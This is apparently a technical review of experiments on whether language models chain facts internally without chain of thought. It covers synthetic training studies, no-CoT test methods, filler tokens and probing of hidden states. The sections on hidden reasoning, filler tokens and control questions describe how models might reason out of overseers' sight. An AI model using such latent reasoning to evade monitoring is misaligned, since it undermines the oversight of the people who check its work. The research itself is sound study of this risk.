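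The experiment's training data also caused some small models to fail, regardless of whether the architecture could chain facts. Each person had only four relations, and training included ten two-hop questions for every single-hop question, so memorizing a two-hop answer reduced the total loss 2.5 times as much as memorizing a single fact. These models used up their capacity on two-hop answers and never learned the single facts well. They answered no held-out questions correctly, although chaining would have let them answer more of the training questions too. An experimenter who finds no inference should therefore check whether a different mixture of single-hop and two-hop questions changes the result.

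### People who never appear in a composed sentence

Karmim and colleagues used invented biographies to bring this kind of hold-out closer to ordinary language. They divided the people into two halves, and each person's friend and enemy came from the same half as that person. Only one half also appeared in composed sentences in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on two-hop questions about three quarters of that half, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the other half.

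Two-hop accuracy for unexposed people never rose above 2%. For exposed people, it depended on the form of the added text:

| Composed text in pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") | 2% |
| Sentences that omit it ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") | 54% |
| Structured records that omit it | 71% |
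| Sentences and records, both with and without the bridge | 76% |

The sentence that omits Delia Crane is a composed fact, which a model could recall. The paper describes the test questions as held out from fine-tuning, but the composed sentences in pretraining come from the whole exposed half. The paper mentions no step that removes the tested facts from those sentences, so the 76% may be mostly recall.

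The accuracy figures also suggest recall. In the condition where overall accuracy was 76%, the model succeeded on only 60% of the questions for which it answered both single-hop questions correctly. If it knew both facts for half of the questions, it must have answered 92% of the others correctly, since 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.76. Inference needs both facts, so it can't work better when one is missing, but a model can recall a stored answer without knowing either.

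This calculation assumes that both figures come from the same runs and scoring, which is doubtful. The paper reports 99% accuracy on single facts for the same people, but only 60% on naming someone's friend or enemy. Those are two of the eight kinds of single-hop question, so if the kinds are equally common, the average can't exceed 90%. The researchers could settle the matter by leaving some composed facts about exposed people out of pretraining and testing the model on those.

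The evidence for the failure on unexposed people is stronger. Composed text made up 70% of the training data in these runs, so the models had plenty of practice with such sentences. Increasing the size from 124 million to 774 million parameters didn't help in the runs without added text. The earlier figure of 97% recall of single facts comes from runs without composed text, which left more room for ordinary biographies. In the run with 76%, the model recalled 82% of single facts about unexposed people. If its errors on the two facts were independent, it would still have known both facts for about two thirds of the questions, far more than the 1% it answered.

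The hold-out is so strict that a failure doesn't reveal which step went wrong. In training, an unexposed person's friend was never a bridge entity, and neither of the two facts appeared in a composed sentence.

### The effect of predicting every word

Language models learn to predict every next token, but according to Zhang and Chen, the controlled studies by Wang and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues trained their models to predict only the answer. To test whether this difference matters, Zhang and Chen built two separate graphs, A and B, with the same 50 relations and with 500 entities and 5,000 atomic facts each. Training included all the atomic facts from both graphs but only 10,000 composed facts, all from graph A, so no entity in graph B had served as a bridge during training.

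Three existing designs, a standard eight-layer transformer, a looped transformer and a more elaborate looped model called DiscoLoop, scored at most 1.2% on graph B with either form of training. All three also scored below 32% on held-out questions from graph A, which weakens the result as evidence about unfamiliar bridge entities. Graph A had only two composed facts for each atomic fact, compared with 7.2 in the run described above, and the models still failed on graph B when that number was doubled. But Zhang and colleagues found that a looped model could answer all four kinds of question, so looping seems to need enough composed examples to work.

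Zhang and Chen then designed looped models, called Baton, that pass the bridge entity from the first loop to the second as a token embedding. This is the vector that represents a word when it first enters the model. The three variants differ in where they compute the bridge. The table gives their average accuracy on graph B at its peak and near the end of training under the ordinary next-token loss:

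| Variant | Answer-only training, peak | Next-token training, peak | Next-token training, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 78% | 49% |

The researchers found that Baton-H collapsed because two tasks competed at the same position. If Ann's boss is Ben, the word after "Ann's boss's" may be "friend", "teacher" or any other relation that Ben has. Baton-H computes Ben at the position where next-token training also requires it to predict that word. Removing that word as a training target raised Baton-H's average peak accuracy on graph B from 0% to 93%, but its accuracy later fell to 6%.

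The late decline remains unexplained. It continued in Baton-Q₀ even when the researchers replaced each unpredictable next word with the exact probabilities of all the possible words. Testing only the final model would understate what it could do earlier in training, just as testing the model of Wang and colleagues at 14,000 steps would have understated what it could do later. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy throughout training. They should also report it for several random seeds, because the six runs of Baton-Q₀ ended with accuracies between 14% and 86%.

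The researchers changed Baton-Q₀ to pass the bridge as an unconverted hidden state instead of a token embedding. As they had predicted, the model then answered almost none of the questions about graph B correctly, although its first loop still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of them. This agrees with Shi's finding that fine-tuned facts become much easier to combine when the bridge has a representation the model already uses.

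### More hops need many more examples

Next-token training doesn't prevent success on II questions. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture to predict every token and reached nearly 100% accuracy on held-out two-hop questions. With enough examples, the same architecture also learned three-hop and four-hop questions. Their larger dataset has 500 entities and 20 relations, and they counted a task as learned above 80% accuracy:

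| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest tested training set that worked | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With half as many training examples as in the successful runs, accuracy was only 4.9% for three hops and 6.3% for four. The researchers conclude that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of hops. They tested only three hop counts and widely spaced training sizes, which isn't enough to establish an exact growth rate, but a smaller dataset showed the same pattern.

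The growth comes from the number of possible relation sequences, which is 20² for two hops and 20⁴ for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 examples were enough. A model trained first on two-hop questions, then three-hop, then four-hop needed only 100,000 four-hop examples instead of 2 million. Mixing all three from the start helped much less.

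These are II tests, though the researchers didn't use that term. In the two-hop dataset, each second fact belongs to about 20 possible questions, and half of all questions went into training. The chance that a given second fact never appeared in training as a second step is therefore about 0.5²⁰, or one in a million. So the high accuracy doesn't contradict the failures on IO and OO questions.

Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers L has to grow with the number of hops k, in the worst case and if the model's attention doesn't depend on the head entity:

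L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the numerical precision in bits, d the width of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768 and 12 heads, 16-bit precision gives a denominator of about 1.2 million. The theorem would then require a second layer only for questions with more than 1.2 million hops. It shows that depth must eventually increase but sets no useful limit for two, three or four hops. The evidence that models use successive layers for successive hops comes from the experiments.

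### How far the results apply to large models

Some of the artificial features probably don't matter much. Wang and colleagues gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and surname, and found that this delayed success on II questions but didn't prevent it. Larger models learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern. Yao and colleagues found that models with up to 770 million parameters, and a GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text, still needed many more examples as the number of hops grew.

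The fine-tuning results for large models fit part of the pattern. Balesni and colleagues succeeded when they combined an invented first fact with a real second one, which resembles an OI test, but not when both facts were invented, which resembles an OO test.

The rule that each fact used as a second step needs its own practice in that role seems too strict for a model with extensive pretraining. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, OLMo could use an invented fact about who is mayor of Tokyo as a second step without such practice, though their measure was lenient. OLMo may have already learned a general way to use facts about Tokyo as second steps during pretraining.

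The data requirements don't carry over directly to large models either. Greenblatt found that some current models can answer three-hop questions, and Subramani saw GPT-6 Astra answer a few with four or five hops. If every kind of four-hop question needed millions of examples, current models should fail on unusual ones. Ordinary text contains compositions of many lengths and difficulties, so large models may benefit from something like the gradual training order that cut the small model's data requirement to a twentieth. Ye and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary guidance for large language models.

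But training on realistic text doesn't guarantee success. In the birth-year test from *Physics of Language Models*, only the largest transformers did clearly better than guessing, and all the other models in the comparison scored within five points of it. Every model could find a stated birth year, since each scored at least 99% on a one-hop version without background text. Questions about cities and colleges gave similar results.

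The author attributes this failure mainly to a lack of suitable examples in the training text. In an earlier synthetic experiment, a much smaller transformer, with added layers that mix neighbouring tokens, quickly learned a multi-hop retrieval task once training included examples of it. Small models are also cheaper to study, so experimenters can afford to vary the data and repeat the training. One run with 8 billion parameters cost roughly $100,000, at least a hundred times as much as a synthetic run.

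But the facts were in the prompt, so this result provides little evidence about combining facts from memory, which Detkov and colleagues found to be a separate difficulty. The tested models had also finished only their first stage of training.

If practice using a fact as a second step also matters in large models, it could help explain why they do so much better with some kinds of bridge entity than with others. People often write about "her home country's capital" without naming the country, but seldom about "the host of the Olympics in her birth year". The first kind of sentence gives a model practice using a fact about a country as a second step. An experimenter with access to an open training corpus such as OLMo's could count these sentences for each fact and test whether the count predicts two-hop accuracy better than the fame of the entities does.

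## Comparing answers with and without chain of thought

Few experimenters can search a large model's training data, but anyone with query access can ask the model each two-hop question twice, once with chain of thought (CoT) and once requiring an immediate answer.

### The four possible outcomes

| With CoT | Without CoT | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model can combine the facts in writing but didn't do so internally |
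| Right | Right | Latent inference, a stored answer or a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | A stored answer, a shortcut or a lucky guess, unless the written steps contain a slip |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks a fact, or the question is faulty |

The first row is the most informative. Suppose a model immediately answers "Linda McCartney", but correctly names John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as his wife when it writes out its steps. Missing knowledge can't explain the wrong answer, and the model evidently had no stored answer or shortcut strong enough to produce the right one. This is stronger evidence than correct answers to the two single-hop questions alone, because the model recalled both facts in response to the two-hop question itself.

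Correct answers both with and without chain of thought support latent inference only if the experimenter has other evidence that the composed fact was absent from training and that no shortcut leads to it.

When only the immediate answer is right, a plausible explanation is that the model memorized it. Asked who married the performer of "Imagine", a model that believes Paul McCartney performed the song will name the wrong wife if it reasons in writing, yet it may have memorized the answer "Yoko Ono". But a mistake in the written steps can produce the same pattern, for instance if the model correctly names John Lennon and then picks his first wife, Cynthia. Someone has to read the written answers to tell these cases apart. A few cases will also arise by chance. If a model's written answers are right on 95% of attempts and its immediate ones on 40%, and the two vary independently, then 0.05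 × 0.40 = 2% of questions will show this pattern even if the model has memorized none of the answers.

### Getting an immediate answer

The instruction for answering without chain of thought should forbid explanation and specify the form of the answer. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer immediately in a fixed format, with only a number after the word "Answer". Subramani told GPT-6 Astra to make its first token the final answer and to reply with one word.

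A fill-in-the-blank prompt leaves less room for explanation than a question does. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions can continue "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A chat model needs a marked blank and an instruction to write only what belongs in it. Even then, it may write "John Lennon's wife, Yoko Ono", which puts the bridge entity into the text before the answer.

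Solved examples show the model what a bare answer looks like. Greenblatt normally placed 10 solved questions before the test question, each as a separate exchange. He used 20 for Google's Gemini models because this made them reason in writing much less often. The examples must not contain facts that the test questions need. They can also raise accuracy, so a fair comparison between models uses the same number for each. If that isn't possible, the experimenter should report the difference in the number of examples.

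Some companies let users write the beginning of the model's reply, which researchers call prefilling. If the reply already starts with "Answer:", the next token has to begin the answer. Greenblatt did this with Anthropic's models. For most other models, he put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message, which is weaker because the model can still open its reply with something else. With an open model, the experimenter controls the whole text. Kimi K2.5, for example, is trained to think in a marked block before it replies. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) suppressed this reasoning by supplying an empty block that was already closed.

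A limit on the length of the reply still allows short reasoning. Greenblatt allowed Gemini 20 tokens, which is enough for "John Lennon, so Yoko Ono". The experimenter therefore also has to reject replies that name the bridge entity. A text search for the name can catch most of these, though it must not reject "Yoko Ono Lennon" just because it contains "Lennon". The experimenter should also reject replies that list candidates, such as "Yoko Ono or Cynthia Lennon", since they give the model several chances to be right. In his two-hop study, Greenblatt counted a reply as wrong if anything came before the answer, except for a few stock openings such as "the answer is".

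Leaving rejected answers out of the total can distort the score. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 240 right. Its accuracy is 40% on the usable answers but only 24% on all questions. The 40% is a fair estimate only if the questions with usable answers are a random sample, and a model may well be more likely to start explaining when a question is hard.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports a result that may show this distortion. The researchers tested 13 models on arithmetic with and without filler tokens, which are meaningless text, such as a count from 1 to 100, placed before the answer. Claude Opus 4.6's score appeared to rise from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler tokens. But users can't prefill this model's replies, and the researchers warn of possible selection effects.

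Their margins of error suggest how large those effects could be. For most models, the margins are consistent with about 1,000 answers. Those for Opus 4.6 correspond to only about 410 answers without filler (2.4 points) and 80 with it (3.1 points). If the 80 were mostly answers to easy problems, the model could have scored 91.7% without any help from the filler. Experimenters should publish the number of rejected replies in each condition and compare accuracy on the questions that produced usable answers in both.

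### Models that may reason out of sight

Many commercial models reason before they reply, and users can't turn this off in some of them. A company may also hide all or part of the reasoning, so a model may have reasoned before giving a reply that looks immediate.

Greenblatt faced this problem with Gemini 3 Pro. He reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. He prefilled the answer and counted a reply as incorrect if it included any reasoning. The unusual format might have made Gemini perform worse. Gemini might also sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text, which would have inflated its score. Greenblatt put the probability of a large overestimate from this cause at slightly below 10%.

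Greenblatt's best evidence against hidden reasoning is that Gemini stayed near chance on four-hop questions. When allowed to write out its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than 95% of the questions correctly at every number of hops, so Gemini should have solved many of the four-hop questions if it had often been reasoning without writing it down. He also found that raising the 20-token limit made little difference.

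Any no-CoT test can check for hidden reasoning by including control questions that the model answers easily when it can write out its reasoning and almost never when it can't. Subramani's prompts included a coded message, which GPT-6 Astra failed to decode in all 20 attempts. OpenAI's interface also showed zero reasoning tokens for every reply in that test, but that count depends on the company's own accounting. Control questions don't depend on it, although they can miss a model that reasons in secret only occasionally.

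### GPT-4o on SOCRATES

Yang, Kassner and colleagues compared answers with and without chain of thought (CoT) on SOCRATES, their set of questions filtered by corpus search. Of the questions whose atomic facts it knew, GPT-4o answered 92.8% correctly with CoT and 7.6% without it, so missing knowledge can't explain the gap of about 85 points. The researchers found almost no questions that were answered correctly only without CoT.

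That finding required counts for individual questions. GPT-4o got 7.2% of questions wrong with CoT, so if both percentages refer to the same questions, up to 7.2% of them could have a right immediate answer and a wrong CoT answer.

The near-absence of such cases is still only weak evidence that GPT-4o hadn't memorized the answers, because it knew both facts and would normally succeed with CoT whether or not it had also memorized the answer. The main evidence against memorization is the corpus search.

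The 7.6% also reflects the mix of questions, because GPT-4o did far better with countries as the bridge (84.5%) than with years (5.7%), its worst type. If a fraction x of the questions had a country as the bridge and all the others did only as well as the year questions, then

0.845x + 0.057(1 − x) = 0.076,

which gives x ≈ 2.4%. Since other types did at least as well as years, country questions can't have made up more than this share of the average. The large gap between written and immediate answers therefore describes GPT-4o's difficulty with years much better than it describes two-hop questions in general.

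### Greenblatt's chains of unrelated facts

Greenblatt's dataset links facts from different fields through numbers, as in the question about Tesla's age at death and radon. Each chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as a person's age at death, an element's atomic number or the number of seats in a state legislature. The second step uses this number to identify an element, a US state by its order of joining the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. A third step can be to find the state's flower or motto, or the winner's year of birth.

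One three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. The chain can continue to a fourth step if the third produces another number, such as the day of the month an actor was born.

The filler in these tests was a count from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
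|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

Guessing affects low scores much more than high ones. If a model guessed the correct answer to 5% of two-hop questions, the most that Greenblatt's templates should allow, and recalled no memorized two-hop answers, Gemini 3 Pro with filler would have inferred the answers to (0.60 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 58% of the remaining questions. The same calculation gives 27% for Opus 4 with filler and only 5% for GPT-4.

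Missing facts explain very few failures for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly. At that rate, it would get both facts right for about 99.4% of two-hop questions. With reasoning allowed, it answered 96.8% of all the chains correctly. Greenblatt reports these checks only for Opus 4.5, so missing facts may explain some of GPT-4's failures.

Accuracy falls more steeply from three hops to four than one would expect if each link failed independently. A two-hop question has one link between facts, and Gemini with filler got 60% of these questions right. If each further link succeeded at the same rate, Gemini would get 0.60² = 36% of three-hop questions right, close to the 34% that Greenblatt measured, and 0.60³ = 22% of four-hop questions, far above chance. Perhaps the network runs out of layers before it can retrieve the fourth fact. But the longer chains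 also tend to use harder facts, such as the birthdays of award winners, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Greenblatt also tested whether the difficulty lay in following the links. He gave Opus 4.5 a table for each step, listing for example every year in the set with its Nobel laureate, so that the model only had to match entries. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Detkov and colleagues found a similar contrast between facts in the prompt and facts in memory. Layer order may explain the contrast, because attention can look up an entry in the prompt in many layers, but a stored fact is available only in the layers that hold it.

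Another comparison separates recalling several facts from using one result to find the next. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without chain of thought. He proposed testing this by asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The question had been public for years, so the models may have memorized the answer. Greenblatt therefore generated many new sums of the same kind. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of them right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%.

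He then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini. A model can retrieve both numbers in the same layers, but it can't look up the element until it has added them. The number of steps that depend on an earlier result is therefore a better measure of a question's difficulty than the number of facts in it.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

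In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. They warn that larger models might behave differently, and Greenblatt's 2025 study found measurable gains from filler or repeated questions in models as early as Claude 3 Opus. The gains don't depend on counting. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45% without filler, 51% with a count to 300, 50% with rows of dots and 51% with meaningless Latin.

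A reader of that study suggested that the prompt might simply be encouraging the model to try harder, since it included an announcement of extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this by removing the filler and the announcement separately. Accuracy was 51.1% with both, 50.4% with only the filler, and 45.8% with only the announcement, so the filler tokens themselves evidently made the difference.

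Repeating the question often works as well or better. Opus 4.5 solved 46.2% of generated arithmetic problems when given one copy of the problem and 60.4% when given ten. In the first copy of "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", the model's hidden state at "spouse" contains nothing about the song, but in a second copy it can include information from the whole question. This may be why repetition helps, though Greenblatt's results don't establish the cause.

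Repeating the question can also make up for missing examples. With no worked examples, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% on the sums of facts when the prompt contained one copy of the question, and 84.7% when it contained five. An experimenter who tried only the single-copy prompt would have underestimated the model's ability by 20 points.

Too much filler can lower accuracy. In the arithmetic test, Opus 4.5 peaked at 58.7% with a count to 100 and fell to 55.5% with a count to 1,000. The type of filler also matters for some models. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 types on the open model Qwen3-235B. The types that hurt accuracy most when the prompt had no examples helped most when it had five or ten. Qwen3.5-397B dropped to nearly 0% on multiplication after lists of animals or fruits because it stopped using the short answer format. The experimenter should therefore choose the type and length of filler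 on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another.

### Whether filler still counts as latent

An answer that follows fixed filler can still come from latent inference. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't name or encode a bridge entity such as John Lennon. If the experimenter supplies the filler, the model can also process it together with the question in a single forward pass.

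Filler gives the network more positions at which it can retrieve facts and combine results, but it doesn't increase the number of steps the network can perform in sequence. If the network identifies Lennon in layer 20 at the end of the question, a filler position can use that result only from layer 21 onwards.

Brauer and colleagues tested this on open models. One of their two-hop questions asks for the last letter in the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. Filler raised accuracy on such questions from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. These percentages aren't comparable with Greenblatt's because letters are easier to guess. For example, most element names end in "m". But guessing alone probably doesn't explain the gains, since the questions were the same with and without filler.

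On their tasks, filler before the question had no benefit. We would expect this if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question, because positions before the question can't contain anything about it. In a separate task with systems of equations, the researchers found the intermediate values spread over the filler positions, in the same order of layers as when DeepSeek V3 answered without filler. With written CoT, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. By this measure, filler resembles ordinary silent computation more than CoT, although the researchers caution that they compared the patterns only by eye and on one task.

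Filler can improve answers even when the model does no work on the problem at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues blocked those positions in Qwen3-235B from receiving any information from the text before them, and the gain remained on multiplication problems presented without worked examples. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention. An improvement with filler therefore doesn't prove that the extra positions helped to chain two facts. Blocking those positions from the question would test this for two-hop questions on an open model.

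When a model writes its own filler, it could use the filler to record an intermediate number, for example by counting to 37 for one question and to 86 for another. Experimenters can prevent this by fixing the text in advance and rejecting any reply that departs from it. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write its own filler, it did so in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with a count to 25.

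It is useful to report accuracy both with and without filler, since the two scores serve different purposes. Accuracy without filler is closer to what the network can do at the end of the question. Greenblatt considers accuracy with filler more relevant to the risk of hidden reasoning, since a model in real use usually has many other tokens it could use in the same way.

### Results from later in 2026

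Broader tests also show that models can do more without CoT than they used to. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. They measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. Without CoT, GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019 (every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691).

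Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, so memorized answers contribute to this trend. But the method may also underestimate the models. Ward and colleagues point out that reasoning models may do worse when forced to give short answers because this is so unlike their training.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was well above the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon on the same tasks at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly every task. The model improved markedly on tasks that depend on a sequence of steps, including chains of look-ups.

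Subramani's test of Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used four versions of one question to vary the length of the chain. All four have the same answer, a chemical element. The longest version starts from Einstein's birth city and leads to a river, then to a capital city on that river, then to the inventor the city's airport is named after. The number of letters in the inventor's surname is the element's atomic number. Each shorter version supplies the answer to one more step.

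| Question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Because the end of the chain stays the same, the fall in Astra's accuracy must come from the added steps or the change in wording. The 20% on the longest version is weak evidence because most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a guess among the six corresponding elements would be right about one time in six. The difference between 62% and 70% is also well within sampling error. All the attempts use a single chain, so they can't show how often Astra would succeed on other chains of the same length. Testing a few hundred chains with the same design would show this.

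Astra's success doesn't require a much deeper network. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 Chinese article from 华尔街见闻, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Subramani suspects that Astra's reported looping gives the model a second chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers. That would matter more for chains than the extra depth alone.

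### Comparing the newer results with those from 2024

GPT-4o's 7.6% on SOCRATES and Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on Greenblatt's questions do not show that models became eight times better at latent inference. The SOCRATES figure covers only questions whose facts GPT-4o knew, whereas Greenblatt scored every question. Gemini also had filler and 20 worked examples. The two sets of questions also use different facts, which can change a model's score considerably.

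Comparing models on the same questions avoids most of these problems. On Greenblatt's two-hop set, GPT-4 scored 9.7% and Gemini 46% even without filler. GPT-4's score is not far from GPT-4o's 5.7% on SOCRATES questions with a year as the bridge, which are the closest match to Greenblatt's because both use a number as the intermediate step. The older models' low scores on both sets suggest that Greenblatt's questions aren't unusually easy and that the newer models are better at two-hop questions.

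The improvement hasn't been steady. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5 on these chains, so a model's release date or general ability may not predict its score.

The near-zero scores on years, and on pairs of invented facts, made it seem plausible in 2024 that models fundamentally couldn't do two-hop reasoning without CoT. Balesni and colleagues noted that, because two-hop reasoning is so basic, such a limit would probably mean many complex tasks require CoT as well. Greenblatt's results rule out this limit for facts learned in ordinary training, at least for chains of two or three hops. It is still unknown how well the same models would combine two newly invented facts, because nobody has reported that experiment for Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra.

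## Reading the intermediate answer in the hidden states

With an open model, an experimenter can check whether the hidden states represent the intermediate answer, John Lennon. If the model inferred "Yoko Ono" in two steps, some hidden state should represent Lennon before any represents Ono. Lennon should appear at the last token of "Imagine", and Ono at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

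A hidden state is a list of several thousand unlabelled numbers, so researchers need a way to read an entity's name from it. They mainly use the logit lens, trained probes and Patchscopes. Each method can miss an entity that is present or find one that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

### Three reading methods

The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it came from the last layer. The experimenter takes the hidden state h at "Imagine" after some layer, applies the model's final normalization, multiplies by the output matrix W, and converts the scores into probabilities:

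p = softmax(W · norm(h)).

The probability or rank of "John" then serves as a measure of how strongly the state represents Lennon. This requires no training and very little computing time. But it assumes that the layer already encodes information in the form the last layer uses, which is least likely to be true in early layers. It also reads only single tokens, and "John" could also begin "John Legend".

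With a trained probe, the experimenter doesn't have to assume what form the intermediate answer takes in the hidden states. They run the model on many questions with known bridge entities, record the hidden states, and fit a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the bridge from them. But the probe may learn the facts itself. If "Imagine" appears in its training questions, it can learn to predict "Lennon" from the title alone, even if the model never retrieved him. The test questions should therefore use Lennon songs that weren't in the training questions.

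Patchscopes uses the model itself as the reader:

1. Run the two-hop question and record the hidden state at "Imagine" after a chosen source layer.
2. Run a second prompt that names a few entities, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder "x". At a chosen target layer, replace the hidden state of "x" with the recorded one.
3. Let the model continue the text, and check whether it names John Lennon.

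Patchscopes gives full names without any training, but it assumes that the model can interpret the inserted state in its new context. It also gives the model extra layers to work with. A state that contained only "performer" and "Imagine" might still produce "John Lennon", because the remaining layers could retrieve his name during the second run. Patchscopes could then place the bridge at too early a layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) also cites evidence that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted state.

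### Recall of the bridge, and its use

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) tests the two steps separately. It uses 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. The recall score is measured at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and is the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge's name.

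They compared each score with the score for the same name in an altered prompt. One alteration replaced the song, for example with "Thriller". The other kept the song but changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model retrieves Wonder as the singer, his score should be higher in the original prompt. By chance, it would be higher in 50% of comparisons. The table shows the results for Llama 2, each at its best layer.

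| Share of prompts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge scores higher than with another song or other head entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Bridge scores higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Raising the bridge's score makes the answer more consistent | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Changing the relation is the stricter test, because the title "Superstition" may be enough to raise Wonder's score.

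The 71% for the smallest model comes from its last layer, which is too late to help with a second step. The hidden state there affects only the prediction of the next token, and a writer could well continue "the singer of 'Superstition'" with a comma and "Stevie Wonder". The researchers validated their score by showing that raising it in the middle and later layers usually made the model more likely to name the bridge after a comma, which suggests that the score partly measures how likely the model is to write the name. When they changed the relation instead, the peak was at layer 20 of 32, which leaves enough layers for a second step.

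The last row of the table concerns the use of the bridge. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the next token after the two-hop prompt, p₂, with those after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p₁:

consistency = −½ [H(p₂, p₁) + H(p₁, p₂)],

where H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when two distributions differ more. They then calculated which small change to the hidden state would raise the recall score fastest, and checked whether that change also raised consistency. The test doesn't require a correct answer, so it also counts cases in which the model uses a false belief about Wonder's mother. A randomly initialized model scored 50%, so 61–65% is only moderate evidence for the second step. Recall improved with model size, but use of the bridge did not.

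When the researchers changed the head entity in the 7B model's prompts, one test succeeded on 71% of prompts and the other on 64%. If the two results were independent, both tests would succeed on 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% of prompts. Both actually succeeded on 46%. This is above the 25% expected by chance, but it adds little evidence that recall and use are part of one process.

The success rate was much higher for some types of question. On prompts about the national anthem of the country led by a given president, both tests succeeded 66–82% of the time across all three models and both alterations. The bridge in these prompts is a country, which is also the bridge type on which GPT-4o later did best in SOCRATES.

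### The bridge behind right and wrong answers

Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes to questions that models had answered correctly and to ones they had failed even though they could recall each fact on its own. They looked for the bridge at the last token of the head entity and for the answer at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the share of questions for which they could read each entity, with the average layer where it first appeared in brackets.

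| Model | Bridge, right answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Correct answer, right answers | Correct answer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% (8.9) | 41% (9.1) | 73% (16.2) | 47% (17.5) |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% (7.7) | 48% (7.4) | 71% (16.9) | 33% (16.9) |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% (8.9) | 46% (11.9) | 74% (13.5) | 40% (17.2) |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% (27.1) | 57% (29.2) | 86% (30.7) | 50% (35.9) |
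| Pythia 6.9B | 75% (5.4) | 78% (4.9) | 80% (14.1) | 65% (13.6) |
| Pythia 12B | 73% (5.0) | 61% (6.3) | 77% (13.5) | 52% (17.2) |

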